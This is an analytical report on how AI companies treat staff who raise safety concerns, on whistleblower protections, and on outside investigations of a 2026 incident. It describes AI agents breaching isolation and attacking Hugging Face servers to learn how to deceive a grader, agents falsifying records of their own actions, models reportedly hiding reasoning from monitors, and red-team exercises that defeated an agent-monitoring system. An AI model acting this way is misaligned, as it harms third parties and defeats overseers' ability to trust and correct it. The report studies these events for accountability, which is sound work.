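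OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It did pause in 2026, but several of those pauses came after an agent had already escaped or attacked someone, which is the pattern Robinson objects to. OpenAI's best counterexamples are its decisions to restrict Astra in August because of what the model might be able to do, and to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

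Robinson's opinion deserves more weight than an outsider's because his job gave him a close view of the evidence behind those 12 launches. A reviewer with the same access could test his opinion by asking which launches he would have delayed, and then reading the results OpenAI had at the time.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a New York Times essay on 11 February because the company was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) quotes her as calling what users had confided to the chatbot an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected it to abandon these promises as its income came to depend on advertisers. Outsiders can check her prediction by saving the promises and comparing them with later versions, and by testing whether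 ChatGPT favours companies that advertise.

Two days earlier Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had published the resignation letter he sent to colleagues. He warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Fifteen days later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the dates alone are very weak evidence that the letter was a protest against that decision. A letter this general could come from someone who had seen serious misconduct or from someone tired of ordinary compromises.

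### Coxon's warning and other forecasts

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views.

Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to win would make companies do later. Some headlines, though, made his warning sound like an eyewitness report of wrongdoing. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) said he was alarmed by what he saw in three years at "the lab", and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, presented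 him as a whistleblower.

His posts do make a claim about what his colleagues believe now. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, in Turkish, reports that he also compared his two employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but were racing to be first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

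Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is better evidence about Anthropic than anything in Coxon's posts, because Hubinger leads the work in question and his admission was embarrassing for his employer, which filed its prospectus less than two months later.

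Even if most researchers share Coxon's fear, they could be wrong about the danger, because being skilled at building models doesn't make someone skilled at predicting their effects on the world. The forecast, like OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, is also almost impossible to refute because it comes with no probability.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, gave a more definite forecast. In Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he put the chance that companies will automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The event and date are specific, but a single 50% forecast fits either outcome equally well, so only a long series of such forecasts could show how good his judgement is. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills humanity at around 50%, NDTV Profit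 reports. Nobody will be able to check that forecast in time to act on the result. Forecasts of smaller events, such as how many times models will escape from test environments next year, would show sooner whose warnings to trust.

### Open letters and anonymous sources

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to allow criticism from staff and set up safe ways to report risks. The letter helps explain why so much staff testimony is vague. Its signatories wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower protections did too little because they cover illegal acts, while many dangers of AI were not yet regulated by law.

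The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* had over 1,100 signatories at its launch and later 1,386. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their employees needed little courage to sign. The total does not show how common the view is. Even if all 1,386 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a quarter of the 5,300 people it employed that September. Those who did not sign may have disagreed or never seen the letter.

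Reports in late November that staff doubted whether upcoming models could be released safely come from a single article by Mills. Tom's Hardware and others repeated it without adding new sources. Mills's sources said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the danger.

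The article's most specific claim is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The company replies quoted by Mills do not address this claim. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Outsiders have some evidence that the unreleased models are powerful, because an Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Other mathematicians can check the proof without seeing the model, but a correct proof would not show whether the model hides its reasoning.

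Outside assessors may soon be able to say more. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four organisations would work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. However, Apollo says it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI block the details of anything that only its employees witnessed.

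### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign publicly are not a representative sample of a company's staff, because contented employees rarely do so. The number of public resignations is also a poor guide to how many staff object. Ten public resignations at a company of 5,000 could mean that 50 employees object and one in five of them resigns publicly, or that 2,500 object and one in 250 does.

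Not every departure is a protest. Fortune (2024) names eight researchers who left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman, who wrote when he left that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason.

An anonymous survey could estimate how common objections are if an outside body ran it, asked the same questions at every company and published how many people declined to answer. It should ask what employees have seen as well as what they fear. Asking "Has a manager overruled your safety objection in the past year?" would be better than asking "Are you worried about AI?" because investigators could compare the answers with the company's records.

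Current employees have strong reasons to be careful about what they say. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026, over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, probably made their colleagues more reluctant to speak. Current employees who know of a problem will therefore tend to understate it in public, so when one of them criticizes the company under his own name, as Hubinger did, it is stronger evidence than the same criticism from someone who has left.

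Staff who leave can still have a financial interest in the company. Sutskever, who left in 2024, estimated in court in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before he would have become entitled to them, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that when the political scientist Robert Reich pressed him about this at Stanford University, Coxon agreed that it was "blood money". Keeping the shares gives little reason to doubt his warning, though it may make him look like a hypocrite. He would probably lose money if governments acted on the warning, unless investors took the alarm as proof of how powerful OpenAI's products are.

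Coxon also told Reich that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research. He has not ruled out going back. Some of the people still at these companies presumably stayed for the same reason, and they may be as frightened as he is.

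## How companies answer staff who object

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it agreed with the recommendations of three safety researchers it had fired eight days earlier. They had asked it to admit outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable and let staff talk openly with safety researchers elsewhere. OpenAI said it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, and it holds most of the documents that would show whether that was the real reason. A company can welcome a proposal and still fire the people who made it, so its statements about safety are poor evidence of how it treats staff who object.

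### Answers short of dismissal

Companies sometimes do what the objectors want, as OpenAI apparently did when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Publicly endorsing a proposal requires less of a company. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but the letter did not commit either of them to slow down.

Executives can also listen to a warning and reject it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites a New York Times report of such a case. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI later admitted the gap in monitoring, but the lawmakers say it did not mention these warnings when it answered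 an earlier letter from them in August.

Reassignment is harder to judge. When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024, it described the change as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Spreading safety researchers across a company might bring their skills to more projects, but it also leaves them without a leader who can argue for them as a group.

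Several people who left OpenAI have described limits on what they could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led work on policy for very advanced AI, wrote when he resigned that these limits had become increasingly restrictive. Kokotajlo had told Fortune two months earlier that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which research was fit to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham later wrote to colleagues that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected that claim in an internal memo, according to Windows Central. Comparing earlier drafts of the research with the published versions would show what OpenAI had removed.

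Google has this problem too, not just OpenAI. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reports that in November 2026, AI researchers there asked the company to remove contract clauses that they think could silence warnings about AI.

### The researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were known for their work on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read the reasoning that many current models write out before answering and look for signs of bad behaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper that called this monitoring a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and argued for preserving it. Jasmine Wang, a co-author, managed programmes on OpenAI's safety team. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according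 to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR story.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to adopt them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

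Korbak and Balesni also worked on the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' records. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began an investigation. The dismissals that followed came weeks after authorities arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI's meetings, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company therefore had a reason besides the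 article to worry about secrecy.

Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the first three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Korbak later wrote that a guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

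The table compares the two accounts, drawing on Hindustan Times, KJZZ and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Claim | OpenAI | The researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Repeated violations of policies on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns" | A pretext; the real reason was their safety work or their openness with outsiders | Disputed |
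| Passing secrets to outsiders | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | Disputed; OpenAI has not said what the information was |
| Signal chats with Greenblatt | The company had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice | The chats are agreed; how much they mattered is unknown |
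| Korbak's contact with METR | The misconduct went beyond work with an outside assessor | Managers told him this was the reason, without details | Disputed |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not the problem | She had asked the company to remove it, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access is agreed; what she did wrong is unknown |
| Written reasons | Not addressed in its statement of 9 October | They received none | Unknown, though OpenAI could easily disprove it |
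| A further breach of trust | There was one, beyond what their letter describes | They do not know what they are supposed to have done | Unknown |
| Their three recommendations | "Strongly" agrees | Made them | Agreed |

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. METR has since hired him.

If OpenAI authorised Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, there is probably a message granting permission, so that should be easy to check. But permission to discuss a proposal does not show what else the two men discussed, and Balesni's deleted messages can no longer be used to clear or incriminate him.

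OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers at once, which looks suspicious, but a fair investigation could have had the same result. A company looking for a leak starts with the people who talk to outsiders, and at OpenAI many of them were safety researchers whose jobs required it. Safety researchers could therefore be fired over leaks more often than other staff even if managers judged every case honestly. But a leak investigation would also be convenient for a manager who wanted to get rid of them. The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare the three with staff who had broken the same rules but had never raised safety concerns. OpenAI questioned other people in September, so it should have the records to do this.

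OpenAI has a partial excuse for refusing to give details. The company generally keeps employment matters private, according to its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Publishing an accusation could also reveal the secret the company was trying to protect, or lead to a defamation suit. None of this explains why OpenAI would refuse to tell the researchers themselves, in writing, what it accused them of doing. If the researchers are right that it refused, that refusal is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's account.

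It still does not prove retaliation. Balesni, who had accused OpenAI of firing the three researchers for putting safety before its interests, later said part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Security staff could have overreacted while executives who disliked the three did nothing to stop it.

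### The colleagues who stayed

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that anyone at OpenAI who did either "could be next, without being told why". These are second-hand reports from people with a grievance, but colleagues who were afraid would be unlikely to confirm it in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi noted that people still at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals.

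The three have been silent, though they posted freely about the dangers of AI shortly before OpenAI fired them. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at more than 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

In their letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Anthropic published such a rule that month, when it gave METR nearly the same access as an employee. Under the rule, Anthropic's staff should share information with METR except in a few categories, such as model architectures. Greenblatt's proposal was about architectures, so the same dispute could arise at Anthropic, but its staff would at least know which topic was forbidden.

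The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That did not happen, and METR was one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. But all three researchers object to the terms, which they consider a retreat from Altman's promise to give assessors the same access as an employee. Balesni, quoted by thezvi, recalls that assessors were already bargaining over small improvements in access during his last week. He says he asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

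The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent their letter on 29 October. They asked Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked OpenAI to maintain the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight existed, apparently unaware that the company had already announced the end of that pause.

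The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November but could not force OpenAI to give any. That may soon change, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The security team's report on the three is the document most worth demanding.

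### Earlier dismissals

In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their bias and environmental impact. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She replied with conditions for staying, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a later date to leave. Google said it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It argued that the paper ignored relevant research, and objected to an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says that Google fired her. The emails support her on the timing, but also show that she raised the possibility of leaving. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

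OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that nobody outside the company knew what the information was. Aschenbrenner later said it was a harmless brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. He believes the real cause was his memo to board members about the company's weak security. thezvi points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which act got him fired, and that this made the company look worse once he repeated it. OpenAI may have learned from this to say less.

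Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, opposed the plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, for alleged sex discrimination against a male employee. She denies the allegation, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. Her opposition to the plan is not evidence that the complaint was false. A complaint of this kind should have left witness statements.

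Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a California suit by an engineer who says Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about its chatbot, Grok. Because the dispute is in court, lawyers can demand documents.

In the cases at Google and OpenAI, the company gave a reason other than the employee's opinions about safety. A company that had fired someone for objecting would also give another reason, because the firing might be illegal and admitting the motive would cause a scandal. The stated reason is therefore weak evidence of the actual motive until someone produces evidence for it.

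### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could cancel departing employees' vested equity if they refused to sign a general release. Equity made up much of their pay, and it vested, or became theirs outright, after they had worked for a set time. The release included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and forbade them to mention that the promise existed.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024. Kokotajlo had left the month before and, as Transformer reported, had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He wrote that he had not known about the clause but should have, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity and had Altman's signature on them. He may have signed them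 without reading them closely, but he was still responsible for the clause.

OpenAI told former staff that month that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. In August 2024, according to CapEdge, Altman announced that OpenAI had removed both the promise and the power to cancel vested equity. Anthropic had also used similar promises in some severance agreements, and one of its founders said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them.

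Anonymous whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Whistleblower Network News reported. Senators also worried that OpenAI's agreements had kept staff from reporting risks to regulators. Schatz and four other senators wrote to Altman, noting that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and asking whether it followed the same practices itself.

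The agreements also make it hard to tell whether a former employee who praised OpenAI or stayed silent before May 2024 was content or was protecting most of his savings.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with its members. In principle the board was the strongest internal check at any AI company, since it belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business and most of its members held no shares. Altman was back within five days, after about 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. Of the directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

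The board lost partly because it never told staff what Altman had been less than candid about. Many employees also had money at stake, since a planned sale of their shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might not have gone ahead without him. In 2026 OpenAI was just as vague about why it had fired the three researchers, but it did not need its employees' approval for that decision to stand.

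The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old directors had acted in good faith but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially. This weakens the review, because staff who still worked for Altman had the most to lose by speaking.

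Later accounts mostly support the board's complaint that it could not rely on what Altman told it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever, also a director, had compiled about 20 examples of Altman allegedly misleading executives. He said under oath in 2025 that much of his material came from Murati, so his account and hers are less independent than they look. Murati's own sworn testimony is more specific and concerns a skipped safety review.

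These accounts also weaken WilmerHale's conclusion that the dispute was not about safety, because a board cannot oversee safety if the chief executive gives it wrong information about safety processes. Lawfare argued in 2024 that the affair could at first have been seen as ordinary corporate politics, but that the departures of Sutskever and Leike made this harder to believe.

OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it during the change. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. This gives a future board a clearer duty, but staff could still threaten to leave, and their shares are now worth far more than in 2023.

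### Which objections the law protects

OpenAI answered a staff letter in June 2024 by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. That October it published a policy on raising concerns, in which it promised not to retaliate against people who report in good faith. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously and said it would not use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

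California's SB 53 gives legal protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter.

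The rule on evidence could matter most. An employee who sues must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for a legitimate reason. If this rule applied to Korbak, Balesni or Wang, OpenAI could no longer rely on a phrase like "breach of trust".

A bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover far more employees nationwide, as well as contractors. It would protect them when they report violations of the law, specific dangers to public safety, health or national security, and security failures that could let someone steal AI technology. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

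The table applies each text to the dismissals as if it had been in force at the time.

| Case | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | No; her paper was not about catastrophic risk | Probably not |
| Aschenbrenner | Perhaps, for his memo to the board | Probably, for the memo, since it concerned theft |
| Beiermeister | Probably not | Perhaps, if she warned of a specific danger to health |
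| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Perhaps, for warnings to managers and directors | Perhaps, for the same warnings |
| The xAI engineer | Depends on how grave a danger he reported | Perhaps |

Both texts protect reports to the authorities and inside the company, but the 2026 dispute was largely about contact with independent experts. Neither text would protect Aschenbrenner for giving a document to outside researchers, or Balesni for his messages to Greenblatt. A conversation with METR is not a report to a government, even if the company has invited METR in.

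The European Union's AI Office opened a secure channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general rules against retaliation have covered such reports. An American employee can use the channel too, but the protection comes from member states' laws, which would be hard to enforce over a job in California. None of the people in the table is known to have reported a breach to the AI Office.

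The laws would do little about OpenAI's old exit agreements or the clauses at Google. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered staff from making protected reports, but not ones that stop them from criticising the company in a newspaper. Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from public criticism, and whether safety researchers are free to criticise their company publicly still depends mainly on the contract it offers them.

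## What outside investigators found that companies had not said

AI companies also set the terms for the outsiders they let inspect them, but in 2026 outside investigators still published important facts that the companies had not. METR and Redwood Research showed that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had worked together to attack Hugging Face, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up slightly more than its own published figure suggested. Neither investigation tested whether a company had stopped or delayed work when it said it had.

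### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a joint report by METR and Redwood, published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. According to the report, OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July and did not pay for it, but gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why, and whether they tried to hide it. The investigators could not look into how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

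OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice. They started with about 80 transcripts, which record everything an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI soon added about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up. On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages and realised that most of the agents involved were missing from their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

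On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, selected with a simple search. The investigators could now match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. With a sample of that size, the true share could be as low as about 95%, which is still far above the earlier 30%.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, using the fuller set, that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests, but they might have missed more skilful ones. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would probably not have heard about any of this.

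### What the agents did, and why

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only one or two agents were previously thought to be responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The investigators looked for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, though between three and six briefly considered it.

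Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader that they expected to check their answers. The Decoder had written in July that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a hacking test, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out the answers within hours. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the way their instructions required, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs. The agents expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in another way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

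If the agents' goal had been to get the answers, OpenAI could have reduced the danger by storing the answers more securely. That would do little about agents that already have the answers and aim to deceive whoever checks their work.

The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on numbers because it depends on the reasoning the agents wrote down. The three investigators had far too much of this to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing the agents' behaviour too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They read many of the key passages themselves.

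### What OpenAI added

The most embarrassing dates came from OpenAI itself, because the questions it had agreed with the investigators did not cover them. OpenAI's technical report traces the agents' unauthorised messages back to 12 May. Around 26 May, one of the company's teams saw this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call linked it to the same hacking test but advised that the test did not need to stop.

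An outage on 4 July led to a second inquiry, which found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

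The two reports agree on when the agents attacked Hugging Face and which models were involved. Both attribute most of the attack to an unreleased research model. OpenAI gives more detail about the damage. It reports that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The joint report explains much better how the agents organised themselves and what they were trying to achieve. OpenAI writes that they were looking for material relevant to their tasks, including solutions, which is true but leaves out most of the agents' interest in deceiving a grader.

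Neither report confirms the other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. OpenAI claims in its report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The investigators thought OpenAI's misuse classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

The investigators also found that at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important organisers of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Neither report explains why. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. It may have been a routine technical fault. If a person shut them down, someone at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before 19 July, when the company says it detected the activity. OpenAI should be able to tell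 which it was from its computer records.

### How long companies waited

The disclosure lag is the time between when a company learns of an event and when it tells the public or the people affected. The table lists the known dates for incidents in 2026.

| Event | When the company knew | When it told others | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages and internet access, from May | One team knew around 26 May | By 26 August | The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
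| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | OpenAI's own alerts, after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July |
| OpenAI's incident at the Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | The Australian government on 10 September | Unclear |
| Gemini's entry into three companies, May | Unclear | Google confirmed it in September | A press inquiry |
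| Claude's entry into three organisations, from April | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic's review of its test runs |
| Meta's incident, August | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The Australian government heard about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. OpenAI learned of the incident only in August and disclosed it between 10 and 40 days later. Google publicly confirmed its own incident at least three months after it happened, but it may have either known and stayed silent or discovered the incident late. Google confirmed it only after a reporter asked, which looks bad, though it may have told the three companies privately before that.

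OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack the day after making the connection (OpenAI, 2026). By then, 24 days had passed since the alert of 27 June, and 56 since one of its teams saw agents misbehaving in May. OpenAI says that in early July the managers responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. If so, nobody deliberately hid the attack, but the company had a serious problem passing warnings upwards. Measuring a company's response time only from the day senior managers understand an event would reward it for keeping them uninformed.

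Companies sometimes disclose problems late for innocent reasons. A company cannot disclose a problem it has not noticed, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in one of Anthropic's misuse classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a regular report on its own risks, although this made its earlier safeguards look worse. A company may also need time to identify the victims, or to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenAI told the maker of the compromised software about one flaw on 6 July, long before it told the public.

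These reasons can justify keeping an event from the public for a while, but they rarely justify keeping it from the victim, who may need to change passwords or look for stolen data. A company that tells the victim at once and the public a month later is probably being careful, but one that tells neither until after a product launch or a share sale deserves much more suspicion. To judge this, outsiders need to know when the first internal alert came, when the company told the victim, and when it told the public. In July METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Those records would fill most of the gaps in the table.

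### What embedded evaluators can see

METR published its pre-release assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. On the same day, in a separate test, OpenAI's agents took control of the internal service that later failed. Outsiders who test a product before release learn little about what is happening elsewhere in the company, which is the main argument for embedded evaluators.

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit outside investigators. Anthropic's October agreement with METR covers the company's offices, hardware and internal tools, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. The agreement excludes the models' architecture, or internal design, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

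Keeping a model's architecture secret is commercially reasonable, but it leaves a gap in the inspection. Architecture affects how much of its reasoning a model writes down, and the investigators at OpenAI relied on written reasoning for most of what they learned about motive. If the next model is harder to monitor, an evaluator who isn't allowed to ask about architecture could miss the reason.

In a pilot at OpenAI, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to detect misbehaviour by its internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that the two had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had also found several in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

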